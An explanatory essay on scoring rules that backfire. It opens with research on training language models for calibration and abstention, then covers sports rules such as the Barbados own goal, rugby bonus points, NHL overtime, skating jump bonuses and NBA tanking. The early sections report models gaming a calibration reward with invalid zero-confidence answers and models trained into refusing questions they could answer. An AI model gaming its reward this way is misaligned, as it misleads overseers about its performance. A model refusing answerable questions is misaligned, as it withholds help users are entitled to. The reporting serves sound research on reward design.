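The logarithmic score, another common choice, subtracts −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The bracket is then ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 when p is 1 percent, 6.9 when p is 0.1 percent, and has no upper limit. No fixed λ works for every p, which is why the proof needs a bounded score. With λ = 1, an honest attempt with a 25 percent chance of being right earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more until the chance of being right reaches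 about 65 percent.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4 percent. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't fall into this behavior and did only slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier score. The toy prompt explicitly offered the invalid answer and most of the toy questions were hard, so the result is stronger evidence that the exploit is possible than that it is likely.

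### How well RLCR worked

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with key paragraphs removed so that the model would often be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which they thought might help the model learn from extreme errors in confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

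| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Other accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Abstention worth 0.5 | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| Calibration score only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

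On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated calibration error. The model trained with only a calibration score learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, as described above.

The abstention run gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Its calibration error was about ten times RLCR's. Damani and colleagues explain that this reward only teaches a model whether its confidence is above the threshold, the same problem as in the earlier example of 0.76 and 0.99. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because in the test they told this model never to abstain and asked it for a confidence figure it had never learned to give.

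RLCR's calibration error was still 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The gain also varied by model. Qwen3-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Models that learn to refuse everything

Training with penalties can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) examines the simplest scheme, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. Early in training, the model abstained so often that it stopped learning. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the model became more accurate but no longer abstained.

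GRPO helps explain the collapse. Suppose a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. Each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, however large or small the penalty is. Once the model abstains in all eight, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can spread from hard questions, the only ones it should affect, to questions the model answers well. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 0.82, and the model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half its questions and a 0.3 chance on the rest.

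| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.2 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easier half | 0.225 |

Training can raise the score by making the model less likely to answer questions in general, since one internal signal influences its responses to many questions. The average reward then rises towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent a model from learning not to answer questions it could solve. If a is the chance that the model answers, a(1 − a) scales both the reward's effect on that choice and the KL penalty's pull towards the original behaviour. This factor falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1 percent of the time, so a model that has nearly stopped answering recovers very slowly. In experiments on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the penalty for wrong answers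 took less than ten training steps to stop the models from answering questions they could still solve. The larger model later began answering again in its only training run. The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average and that questions share a signal. A model that could adjust each question separately would settle close to the intended threshold.

GRPO also changes the threshold for answering. When the model rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer, and GRPO reinforces a right answer exactly as strongly as it discourages a wrong one, whatever the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half, instead of the 0.82 the designer set.

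Che and colleagues recommend the same kind of reward as RLCR. During training, the model must always answer and report its confidence. It abstains only after training, when its confidence is below the threshold. In their experiments, this approach improved accuracy and calibration and increased the share of questions answered.

Other researchers adjust the reward for abstaining. In *TIAR* (2026), abstaining earns 1 on a question the model always gets wrong, 0 on one it gets right half the time, and −1 on one it always gets right. An attempt at even odds is also worth 0 on average, so the break-even point stays at one half, but choosing wrongly between answering and abstaining loses more reward on very easy and very hard questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on agents that search for information, starts with an abstention reward of one minus the estimated chance of success. It then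 lowers the reward when the model refuses too often and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.

Training with a fixed reward can also avoid collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

### False answers that better marking won't stop

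A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if the model can identify its guesses, and the four models in the SimpleQA experiment often couldn't. Without the consistency check, all four scored below 0 at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues also describe causes of error unrelated to marking. Models first learn to imitate a huge body of text, and some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this first stage, even if the text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, and a model can confidently repeat a common misconception.

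Some errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counts letters reliably because it spells the word out first. Penalizing wrong answers might have taught V3 to abstain, but wouldn't have taught it to count letters.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. To do so, the model needs accurate confidence estimates, but right-or-wrong marking gives developers little reason to improve them. The SimpleQA experiment supports the claim that different marking would favour a model with fewer false answers, but it doesn't test whether developers would release more cautious models if leaderboards adopted such marking. Users also rarely state a penalty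 for wrong answers, so a model that abstains well under stated rules may still guess in ordinary use.

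## Extra points in football, rugby and ice hockey

Sports leagues use composite rewards too. A team's place in the table depends on points for results, often with bonuses or goal difference added, and organisers adjust these rules to encourage livelier matches. Leagues record every match, so researchers can compare play before and after a rule change.

*When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016) collects rules that backfired. One of the strangest comes from the qualifying rounds of the 1994 Caribbean Cup, a football tournament for national teams.

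### Why Barbados scored in their own net

The organisers wanted every qualifying match to have a winner. If the score was level after 90 minutes, the teams played extra time, in which the first goal ended the match and counted as two.

On 27 January 1994, Barbados played Grenada in the last match of a three-team group. Only the top team went through, and goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) separated teams with equal points. This was the table before the match:

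| Team | Played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Puerto Rico | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Barbados | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A win was worth three points, so any win would bring Barbados level on points with the other two teams. A one-goal win would leave Barbados on a goal difference of 0, behind Grenada on +1. A two-goal win would put Barbados on +1 and Grenada on 0, so Barbados had to win by at least two.

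They led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. At 2–1, the possibilities were:

| Next event | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No more goals | 2–1 | Grenada go through |
| Barbados score in Grenada's net | 3–1 | Barbados go through if they hold on |
| Barbados score in their own net | 2–2 | Extra time, if the score stays level |
| Grenada score in Barbados's net | 2–2 | Extra time, if the score stays level |

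For Barbados, a draw after 90 minutes was better than a one-goal win. From 2–2, a goal in extra time would make the score 4–2, which was the margin they needed. (Grenada had no reason to equalise either, because an equaliser would have given Barbados the same chance.)

The own goal was the better choice if

chance of holding the draw × chance of scoring first in extra time > chance of an ordinary third goal

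Barbados had scored twice in 87 minutes. At that rate, they had about a 7 percent chance of scoring again in the last three minutes. If they had an 80 percent chance of holding the draw and an even chance of winning in extra time, an own goal gave them a 40 percent chance of advancing. With half an hour left, it would have been a poor choice, because they would have had about an even chance of scoring an ordinary third goal and the draw would have been much harder to hold.

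In the 87th minute, the Barbados defender Terry Sealey and the goalkeeper Horace Stoute passed the ball back and forth, and then Sealey put it in his own net. At 2–2, a goal in either net would put Grenada through, because they would still advance if they lost by one. The Grenada players soon understood why Sealey had done it and headed for their own goal, but half the Barbados team was already defending it while the other half defended the Barbados goal. The score stayed level, and Barbados won in the 94th minute.

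FIFA did not punish Barbados, because the team was trying for the best result the rules allowed. Grenada's coach, James Clarkson, said that whoever came up with the rules "must be a candidate for a madhouse." The organisers dropped the double goal after the tournament.

FIFA was less forgiving in 1998, when Indonesia's Mursyid Effendi scored an own goal against Thailand so that his team would lose and avoid the hosts, Vietnam, in the semi-final. It fined both teams $40,000, and Effendi never played for his country again. Barbados scored their own goal in order to win, whereas Indonesia gained by losing, as teams in some leagues do when a worse record brings a better draft pick.

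The own goal made sense only because a goal in extra time counted double. If it had counted once, extra time could only have given Barbados another one-goal win. The double goal may also be why Barbados needed to win by two. Grenada's goal difference of +2 came from beating Puerto Rico 2–0 with a single extra-time goal that counted double. Had that goal counted once, a 2–1 win would have left Barbados and Grenada level on points, goal difference and goals scored.

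Kendall and Lenten suggest that the organisers could have worked through or simulated close matches in advance. Even a short list of possible results after 90 minutes would have shown that a draw was worth more to Barbados than a one-goal win.

### A league point for the fourth try

In rugby, a team scores a try by touching the ball down beyond the opponents' goal line. A try earns five points, and a kick afterwards can add two. A penalty kick earns three. Organisers want more tries because they are the most exciting way to score.

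In 2003, the Heineken Cup, then the main European club competition, introduced bonus points for its group stage. According to Munster Rugby's *Heineken Cup Bonus Points System* (2003), the organiser's chief executive said they would "encourage and reward positive, attacking play." League points changed as follows:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 2 | 4 |
| Draw | 1 | 2 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
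| Bonus for losing by seven points or fewer | none | 1 |
| Bonus for four or more tries, win or lose | none | 1 |

Both bonuses are jumps. The bonus for a narrow loss gives a beaten team a reason to keep playing. Butler and Butler, in *Incentives and Unintended Consequences*, give the example of a team losing 20–6 with seconds to play. It can't win, but a try and a successful kick would make the score 20–13 and earn a league point.

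Butler, Lenten and Massey (2020), in *Bonus incentives and team effort levels*, tested the try bonus by comparing Heineken Cup matches before and after 2003. Their data run from the 1996/97 season to 2013/14, which gives seven seasons without the bonus and eleven with it. They estimated how likely a team was to reach four tries and to reach five, given the conditions of the match and the competition. They did this first from what was known before kick-off, then from the number of tries a team had already scored. Butler and Butler summarise the results:

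| Did the bonus make this significantly more likely? | Home team | Away team |
|---|---|---|
| Four tries, judged before kick-off | Yes | No |
| Five or more tries, judged before kick-off | No | No |
| A fourth try, for a team with three | Yes | Yes |
| A fifth try, for a team with four | No | No |

The bonus therefore had its effect at the four-try threshold, mostly on home teams, probably because their advantages bring them within reach of four tries more often. Kendall and Lenten describe a similar result from Super Rugby, a southern-hemisphere league. Lenten and Winchester examined the last eight minutes of matches there and found that teams were more likely to score a try when it would earn the bonus.

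Published accounts differ on what happened after the fourth try. In 2019, before the study came out, Lenten wrote in The Conversation's *If you want to know how bonus schemes can come unstuck* that significantly fewer teams scored five or more. He and his colleagues thought that teams eased off once they had the bonus, since most were well ahead and the match was nearly over. According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, however, the bonus raised effort "without reducing production after the bonus is achieved." *Bonus points for tries in rugby create incentives in both directions*, a 2021 blog post, still gives the decline as the paper's finding.

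The 2020 conclusion should stand because it is later and passed peer review. Butler and Butler's table can't show which conclusion is right, since it reports only whether fifth tries became more likely.

The bonus also gives little reason to expect fewer fifth tries. A fifth try earned no league points before or after 2003, so a team with four tries had as much reason to ease off under the old rule as under the new one. The bonus could still reduce fifth tries if players tired themselves out chasing the fourth.

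The chance that a team with four tries scores a fifth can also fall without any team easing off. Suppose 30 of every 100 teams reach four tries without the bonus, and 15 of those score a fifth. The bonus then spurs six more teams to score a late fourth try, with no time left for another. The share of four-try teams that score a fifth drops from 50 to 42 percent, although the same 15 teams still do so.

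Average scores fell by about 15 percent in the seasons with bonuses, though Lenten notes that this may have had other causes.

### Paying for a margin of three tries

France's Top 14 and, since 2016, Super Rugby have instead given the bonus to a winner that scores at least three more tries than its opponent. Unlike a bonus for scoring a fourth try, this one can be lost during the match. A team leading by four tries to one would lose it if the opponent scored another try. The leader therefore has a reason to keep defending, and to attack again if the margin falls below three.

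The margin rule can weaken a losing team's incentive to score. Under the four-try rule both teams can earn the bonus, so a team losing by five tries to three still gains a league point from a fourth try. Under the margin rule, that try earns a league point only if it brings the team within seven points.

Fioravanti, Neme and colleagues (2019), in *Effort of rugby teams according to the bonus point system*, compared the rules with a simple model. Each team chooses how much effort to make, and its chance of scoring the next try is its share of the total effort. Its stake, k, is the number of league points that depend on that try, plus a small extra amount for keeping points from the opponent. If each unit of effort costs c, team A's best effort is

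k_A² × k_B ÷ (c × (k_A + k_B)²)

and team B's is the same with the letters swapped. The table applies this to a team leading by two tries to nil, with c set to 1 and the weight on the opponent's points set to 0.1.

| Rule | Leader's effort | Opponent's effort |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for four tries | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Bonus for a three-try margin | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Without a bonus, the next try changes nothing, because the leader is still winning whichever team scores it. With either bonus, the opponent can earn a point for a narrow loss by scoring once. The leader can also gain from the next try, but only under the margin rule, because a third try would complete the margin.

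The teams in the model look only one try ahead, so under the four-try rule a third try has no value to them, even though it leaves them one try short of a bonus. Real teams plan further ahead, so the model makes the rule look worse than it is.

Fioravanti and colleagues compared the margin rule with the four-try rule at 64 scorelines, with zero to seven tries for each team. They found that the margin rule produced more effort at 16 scorelines, less at six, and the same at the rest. In a second version, where the match continues after each try, the two rules produced almost equal average effort, at 0.18 and 0.1776.

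When the teams were level on tries, however, effort was usually highest without a bonus. With no bonus, the next try decides whether a team is in line for four points or none. The point for a narrow loss reduces that difference to three, which cuts effort by a quarter.

They also analysed 473 matches played between 1987 and 2015, of which 260 used the four-try rule, 120 the margin rule and 93 no bonus. In their regressions, matches under the margin rule had between one and just over two more tries than matches under the four-try rule. Among evenly matched teams, the difference was more than two tries.

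These figures favour the margin rule but can't show that it caused the extra tries, because the competitions that used it may have had a more open style of play anyway. A better test would compare one league before and after it switched rules, as Butler and colleagues did for the four-try bonus. Super Rugby switched, but a year after these data end.

### A point for losing in overtime

The effect the model predicts for level scores also appears in ice hockey, where a team can earn a point for losing. The National Hockey League (NHL), the main professional league in North America, used to give two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. If a game was level after 60 minutes, the teams played up to five minutes of overtime, which ended as soon as either team scored. According to *Overtime Incentives in the National Hockey League (NHL)* (Shmanske and Lowenthal, 2007), the league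 thought teams played overtime too cautiously because they were afraid of losing the point they would get for a tie.

Since the 1999–2000 season, NHL teams tied after 60 minutes have each kept one point whatever happens in overtime, and the overtime winner gets a second. A game decided in 60 minutes is therefore worth two points in total, and a game won in overtime is worth three.

The new rule made it safe to attack in overtime, but it also made reaching overtime more valuable. Suppose a game is level near the end. If overtime always produces a winner and both teams have an even chance there, reaching it is worth an average of 1.5 points to each team. A team that plays for a goal before the end, and has probability p of scoring it, can expect 2p points. Attacking is therefore better only if p is above 75 percent. Under the old rule, overtime was worth an average of one point, so p only had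 to be above 50 percent.

Banerjee, Swinnen and Weersink (2004), in *Skating on Thin Ice*, a study later published in the *Canadian Journal of Economics*, examined this incentive with a model of a whole game. Two equal teams play three periods, with at most one goal in each, and choose whether to attack or defend. In the paper's example, the chances of scoring in a period are:

- 1/4 for each team, if both attack
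- 1/12 for the attacker and 1/16 for the defender, if only one attacks
- 1/20 for each team, if both defend

The next table shows the average league points these chances give a team that keeps to one style all game, assuming that overtime is an even contest and, under the two newer rules, always has a winner. The last row shows a rule that many other leagues use, which gives three points for a win in 60 minutes, two for a win in overtime, one for a loss in overtime and none for a loss in 60 minutes.

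| Rule | Attack an attacking team | Defend against an attacking team | Attack a defending team | Defend against a defending team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHL before 1999 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| NHL since 1999 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| 3-2-1-0 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.58 | 1.50 |

Under the old rule, attacking was better whatever the opponent did. Since 1999, a team facing an attacking opponent does better by defending, because that makes overtime more likely. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that both teams in the example would defend throughout. On these figures, that conclusion is slightly too strong, because attacking a defensive team is still worth a hundredth of a point more than defending against it.

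### What happened on the ice

Banerjee and colleagues compared four seasons before the change with four after it. The share of games level after 60 minutes rose from 20.2 to 22.6 percent, a statistically significant increase. Over an 82-game season, that is about two more overtime games for each team.

Overtime became livelier, as the league had hoped. Before the change, more than 70 percent of overtimes ended without a goal. Afterwards, close to half produced one. The NHL had also cut the number of skaters in overtime from five a side to four, which gives players more room, so the two effects can't be separated in its figures. A minor league, the American Hockey League, made the same changes one at a time. The share of its overtimes without a goal fell from 68 to 59 percent with the extra point and then to 55 percent with fewer skaters, so most of the improvement came from the extra point.

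*Fit to be Tied* (Abrevaya, 2004) also found that the NHL's rule made overtimes more exciting and sent more games to overtime. Lillich, writing for Purdue University, reports that Abrevaya's data covered 7,821 games. Ties would have fallen from 14.1 to 11 percent of games if teams had reached overtime no more often than before, but the actual fall was smaller because more games went to overtime.

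Peter DeBoer, then coaching San Jose, told the Press Herald that any coach starts to think about securing at least a point in the last ten minutes of a game. Tampa Bay coach Jon Cooper said that both teams play for the point in a late tie. But Longley and Sankaran (2007), in *The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey*, disputed Abrevaya's conclusion that all teams gain by defending late in a tied game. The break-even figure above also implies that a team with more than a 75 percent chance of scoring next should attack.

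The incentive also depends on the opponent. The NHL has two conferences, and teams compete for playoff places only within their own. If two teams are competing for the same place, a win in 60 minutes moves the gap between them by two points, and an overtime win moves it by one. Reaching overtime gains neither team anything on average, because their guaranteed points cancel out. If the opponent is in the other conference, its point doesn't affect the team's chance of qualifying, so the incentive applies in full.

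In *Inefficiencies in the National Hockey League Points System*, Lopez (2013) tested this across three versions of the NHL's points rules. Under the version then in force, several teams went to overtime in a significantly higher share of games against the other conference than against their own. Overtime games were also more common in the months before the playoffs, when teams know better how much a point is worth to them.

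This is useful evidence because the two kinds of game have different incentives but the same rules and seasons, so a general change in playing style since 1999 would have affected both. It is less clear how widespread the behaviour was, because the result concerns several teams rather than the whole league, and testing some 30 teams will produce one or two significant results by chance.

According to Daily Faceoff, the Los Angeles Kings played a record 33 overtime games in 2025–26 and lost a record 20 of them in overtime or a shootout, earning a point for each loss. They reached the playoffs despite tying for the league's second-fewest wins in 60 minutes.

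### The case for the point, and the three-point win

The league originally argued that the point would free teams to attack in overtime, and the evidence shows that it did. According to a commentary from Carleton University, the NHL may also like the excitement of shootouts, but a more plausible motive is that the rule keeps the standings close. A dominant team can never earn more than two points from a game, while two middling teams that go to overtime share three. The extra point may therefore be worth some dull third periods to a league that wants many teams in contention late in the season.

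The 3-2-1-0 rule keeps the point for an overtime loss but removes the reward for reaching overtime, because every game is worth three points in total. Late in a level game, overtime is worth 1.5 points and playing for a goal is worth 3p, so the break-even value of p returns to 50 percent. The International Ice Hockey Federation has used the rule since 2006, and many leagues have followed, according to *Bradley-Terry Modeling with Multiple Game Outcomes with Applications to College Hockey* (2021). The Professional Women's Hockey League also uses it (Sound Of Hockey, 2025).

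In 2006–07 the Swiss league copied the NHL's overtime rules but also introduced three points for a win in 60 minutes. *One for sure or three maybe* (Franck and Theiler, 2008) compares the two leagues and reports support for the theory that the NHL's rule sends more games to overtime and that a three-point win can counter this. The comparison is weaker evidence than a change within one league would be, because Switzerland adopted all its changes at once and the two leagues differ in other ways.

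Banerjee and colleagues argued that a three-point win would only partly help, and that some teams would still defend. Their calculation contains a mistake, at least in the 2004 version. Reaching overtime guarantees one point, so a loss in 60 minutes is one point worse than that, but the calculation treats it as two points worse. This makes losing look worse than it is and so favours defence. With the actual points, shown in the bottom row of the table above, attacking is better against either kind of opponent.

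The three-point win would affect moderately strong teams most. Suppose one team has a 70 percent chance of scoring the next goal, and each team would have an even chance of winning in overtime.

| Rule | Favourite plays for a goal | Weaker team plays for a goal | Either team reaches overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHL since 1999 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 3-2-1-0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Under the NHL's rule, even the favourite prefers overtime. With 3-2-1-0 the favourite attacks, but the weaker team still does better to hold out.

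Football's experience suggests that a bigger reward for winning won't necessarily produce more goals. Football leagues raised a win from two points to three and left a draw at one. Butler and Butler report no meaningful increase in goals, and a steady decline over four decades. The review *Tournament design* (2024) cites research by Guedes and Machado in which a larger reward for winning made the weaker team defend more when the gap in strength was wide. The comparison with hockey is loose, because football's change made a match with a winner worth more total points than a draw, while 3-2-1-0 gives every hockey game the same total.

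## Two rule changes: figure skating jumps and the NBA draft

Hockey's 3-2-1-0 rule removes the reward for reaching overtime, but changing a scoring rule can also move a bad incentive elsewhere. In 2018, figure skating cut back a bonus that had led skaters to put jumps in the second half of their programmes. In 2026, the National Basketball Association (NBA) changed its player draft, which had rewarded teams for losing.

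### Ten percent more for a late jump

Figure skaters perform a short programme and a longer free skate, and their total score is the sum of the two scores. Each jump, or combination of jumps, has a base value, and the judges add or subtract points for quality. Until 2018, the International Skating Union (ISU) added 10 percent to the base value of every jump in the second half of a programme, because jumping is harder when skaters are tired.

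The halfway mark was therefore what economists call a notch. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, officials reviewed a combination that Elizabet Tursynbaeva of Kazakhstan had performed almost exactly halfway through her short programme. They decided it belonged to the second half, which raised her score from 57.95 to 58.82.

Russia's Alina Zagitova did all seven of her jumps in the second half of her free skate. The base values below come from the official score sheet, the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2018).

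| Jump or combination, in order | Base value | With 10 percent added |
|---|---|---|
| Triple Lutz | 6.00 | 6.60 |
| Double Axel, triple toe loop | 7.60 | 8.36 |
| Triple flip, double toe loop, double loop | 8.40 | 9.24 |
| Triple Lutz, triple loop | 11.10 | 12.21 |
| Triple Salchow | 4.40 | 4.84 |
| Triple flip | 5.30 | 5.83 |
| Double Axel | 3.30 | 3.63 |
| Total | 46.10 | 50.71 |

The late placement earned Zagitova 4.61 points. Her compatriot Evgenia Medvedeva made five of her seven jumps late and gained 2.83. Both scored 156.65 in the free skate, so Zagitova won the gold medal on her lead from the short programme. Both skaters had placed all three of their jumps late in the short programme, which earned Zagitova 1.97 points and Medvedeva 1.80, according to the ISU's sheet for that event.

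| | Zagitova | Medvedeva |
|---|---|---|
| Actual total | 239.57 | 238.26 |
| Late-jump bonus in that total | 6.58 | 4.63 |
| Total without any bonus | 232.99 | 233.63 |
| Same programmes under the 2018–19 bonus | 234.62 | 235.75 |
| Best jump order under the 2018–19 bonus | 236.81 | 237.02 |

Zagitova won by 1.31 points and gained 1.95 more than Medvedeva from the bonus, but she might still have won under another rule. The last three rows assume that each woman would have skated just as well with her jumps in a different order, and the final gap of 0.21 is far too small to show who would have won.

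Skaters who were fit enough could expect to gain points by jumping late. A triple Lutz earned 0.60 points more after the halfway mark. Compared with an average landing, a fall lost the skater 3.10 points, made up of 2.10 for quality and a 1-point deduction. Moving the jump late therefore raised the expected score unless tiredness increased the chance of a fall by more than 19 percentage points. For a skater who would otherwise earn 1.60 points for quality, as Medvedeva did on her triple Lutz, the limit was about 13 percentage points.

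In *Balancing act*, Hersh counted how leading skaters used the bonus that season. Among the top ten women in the Olympic free skate, Zagitova made seven late jumps, three skaters made five and the other six made four. At the Russian championships, three of the top ten women made all seven of their jumps late. Nine of the top ten men at the Olympics made five of their eight jumps late, but only two made more than one late jump in the short programme.

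### Three paid places

Since the 2018–19 season, the bonus has covered only the last jump of the short programme and the last three of the free skate. These jumps must still come in the second half. Skate Canada's *Application of Credit for Jumps Executed After the Halfway Point* (2018) explains that a jump belongs to the half in which the skater takes off. If a programme stops for three minutes in its first half, the skater gets no bonus for later jumps, which fits the aim of rewarding jumps on tired legs.

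The reform capped the number of bonuses, so skaters no longer gained anything by delaying the first four jumps of a free skate. Under the new rule, Zagitova's seven jumps in the free skate would have earned 1.30 extra points in the order she used, and at most 2.71 in any order. Denise Myers, who coached the American champion Bradie Tennell, told Hersh that programmes would be better balanced. Tom Zakrajsek, another coach, supported the limit but complained about the timing. Many choreographers had expected the ISU to allow two bonus jumps in the short programme and four in the free skate, and had already planned the next season's programmes around that.

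Under the new rule, the order of jumps still affects the score, and a skater gains most by saving the three most valuable jumps for the end. South Korea's Shin Jia nearly did this in the team event at the 2024 Winter Youth Olympics. The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2024) lists four jumps without a bonus, followed by three with one: a triple Lutz–triple toe loop, a triple flip–double Axel and a triple Lutz. The bonuses added 2.46 points to her score. The best possible order would have added 2.70, and finishing with her three least valuable jumps would have added 1.25.

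Japan's Mao Shimada chose differently in the women's event. Her sheet, also from the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2024), lists a triple Axel and an attempted quadruple toe loop as her first two elements, too early to earn a bonus. The triple Axel had a base value of 8.00, so doing it late would have added 0.80 points, a small reward for attempting such a hard jump when tired. The two programmes show that the bonus affects the order of jumps without determining it, but they can't show how most skaters responded.

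The bonus rule stays the same in 2026–27, but Slater (2026) reports in *ISU Congress 2026* that free skates will be limited to six jumps, down from seven. The three jumps that can earn the bonus will therefore make up half of a full set instead of three sevenths.

### How a draft rewards losing

Each year, NBA teams take turns choosing from the new players entering the league. Weaker teams tend to choose earlier, which is meant to even out the competition. A lottery decides the first few picks, and until 2026 the teams with the worst records had the best odds. A team with no hope of reaching the playoffs could therefore improve its odds of an early pick by losing, which is called tanking.

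Traded picks can make the incentive much sharper. A team that trades away a future pick often protects it, keeping the pick if it lands high enough. In 2025–26, the Utah Jazz would keep their pick only if it was in the top eight, so a drop from eighth to ninth would lose them the pick entirely.

Under the old rules, the lottery decided only the first four picks and the remaining teams chose in order of record, worst first, so no team could drop more than four places. A team with one of the four worst records was certain to get a top-eight pick, while the team with the ninth-worst record could get one only by winning one of the four draws. A few extra wins could have lost Utah its pick.

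The league fined the Jazz $500,000 for keeping two of their top players out of the fourth quarter in two games, one of which they still won. WTOP's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* reports that Utah ended up with a top-eight pick. Five teams, including Utah and the Indiana Pacers, won fewer than 18 percent of their games after the All-Star break in February, the most teams ever to do so in one season. The Pacers received a $100,000 fine.

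### Do teams lose on purpose?

A bad team that loses even more games late in the season may be demoralised rather than losing on purpose. Fornwagner (2017), in *Incentives to lose revisited*, tried to separate these two explanations in the NHL, which also gives weaker teams better draft positions. The study covers 26 seasons between 1988 and 2016 and excludes games that went to overtime or ended in a tie.

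Teams that missed the playoffs lost 58.6 percent of their games while they could still qualify and 64.2 percent once they couldn't. After controlling for home advantage and the strength of both teams, Fornwagner found that elimination significantly lowered the chance of winning in 17 of the 26 seasons, by 9 to 26 percentage points. Playing at home raised it by about 13 percentage points. The longer a team had been out of contention, the less likely it was to win.

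The evidence for strategy comes from which players got ice time. Fornwagner rated each player by how many more goals his team scored than conceded, per game, while he was on the ice. Before elimination, a player one standard deviation better than average got about 21 seconds more ice time per game than an average player, but afterwards he got about 3 seconds less. Coaches and managers control ice time, so players' disappointment can't easily explain the change. But a team with nothing left to play for might also rest its best players or try out young ones, even if there were no draft.

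The NHL changed its lottery several times during those years, and flatter odds did not consistently reduce the effect. The effect was largest in 2015, after the league cut the last-placed team's chance of winning the lottery from 25 to 20 percent and raised better teams' chances. In 2016, when the league began drawing the top three picks by lottery, elimination had no detectable effect. However, the data include only one season under each of these versions, and the quality of the available players also matters. The 2015 draft included Connor McDavid, one of the most coveted prospects in years.

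According to Fornwagner's review of earlier research, two studies found that NBA teams lost more when the draft gave them a reason to, and another found a similar pattern in American college sport. A study of Australian football found no drop in effort, perhaps because a lower finish brought too little benefit. Overall, teams probably respond to draft incentives, but this research doesn't establish how strongly they will respond to a particular set of odds.

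### The lottery approved in 2026

On 28 May 2026, the NBA's board of governors approved a new lottery by 29 votes to 1. It starts with the 2027 draft and expires after 2029 unless the board renews it. Hoops Rumors' *NBA's Board of Governors Approves 3-2-1 Lottery Reform Plan* (2026) reports that the league will draw all 16 lottery picks, so a team's record alone will no longer decide any of them.

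The number of lottery balls a team gets depends on where it finishes. The teams placed seventh to tenth in each of the league's two conferences enter the play-in, a short knockout for that conference's last two playoff places. The ball counts and first-pick odds below are from theScore's *NBA approves lottery reform, anti-tanking measures*.

| Finish | Balls each | First pick | Top-eight pick | Pick 13 to 16 | Average pick |
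|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% | 46% | 0% | 8.1 |
| Fourth- to tenth-worst | 3 | 8.1% | 61% | 20% | 7.4 |
| Ninth or tenth in conference | 2 | 5.4% | 46% | 35% | 9.1 |
| Loser of seventh against eighth | 1 | 2.7% | 26% | 60% | 11.6 |

The groups have 6, 21, 8 and 2 balls, 37 in total. The last three columns are approximate, calculated from the number of balls on the assumption that the league draws one team at a time, without replacement. The three worst teams can fall no lower than 12th, so the calculation gives any of them still undrawn the last picks up to and including the 12th.

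The calculation leaves out two limits on repeated high picks. A team's own pick cannot be first in two consecutive years or in the top five in three consecutive years. The second limit means Utah's 2027 pick can be no higher than sixth. TSN's *NBA's BOG votes to expand lottery, addresses tanking problem* notes that the Jazz have already traded that pick to the Memphis Grizzlies, the only team to vote against the reform.

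### On each side of the new boundaries

Suppose a team goes into its last game with the third-worst record, and a win would lift it to fourth-worst. The team used to have an incentive to lose, but winning now raises its chance of the first pick from 5.4 to 8.1 percent and improves its average pick by a little more than half a place.

Winning does have a drawback, because the team can't fall below the 12th pick with the third-worst record but has about a one in five chance of doing so with the fourth-worst. A cautious team might prefer the guarantee, but most teams probably care more about the very top of the draft, where the best prospects go, and for them winning is better. The three teams below this boundary have the same odds, so the worst team gains nothing in the lottery by finishing last instead of third-last.

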